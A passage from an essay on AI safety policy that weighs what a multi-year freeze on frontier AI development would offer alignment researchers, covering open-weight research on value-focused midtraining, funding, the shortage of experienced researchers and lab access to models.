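Researchers can already download models that do not change. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied a training stage between pre-training and alignment training, in which a model trains on documents about its intended values. Models given different documents could adopt different values even after identical alignment training. According to zozbot234, a commenter on Hacker News, the experiments used open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion weights, and the modified versions are public. Anyone can continue this research with or without a freeze.

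A freeze would therefore have to give researchers something that open weights do not, and the clearest candidate is more time before the next dangerous system arrives. Resolution notes that if separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have very few exchanges. At that rate, three years would allow six exchanges, and a five-year freeze would add ten.

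Money is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. Resolution will receive $108 million from Coefficient Giving, and another $52 million if it hires successfully and needs the computing power (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). A freeze might even reduce the money for safety research, because companies that could not release better products might cut their safety teams along with other staff.

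Experienced people are scarcer. Resolution says there are too few to lead new research groups, and admits that its own recruiting may worsen the shortage. It does not currently plan to hire beginners who need a lot of supervision. A freeze of several years would give other organisations time to train beginners, but a plan would have to include funding for this.

Open weights also give researchers only partial access. Kutasov and colleagues could go back to the original version of a Claude model and change its later training. Outsiders would need Anthropic's permission to do this, and Resolution expects laboratories to demand strong security before they share their most advanced models. Even without a freeze, governments could require companies to give approved researchers access. But a freeze might make companies less reluctant to do so, because a rival that learned their secrets could not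 legally use them to train a stronger model until the freeze ended.
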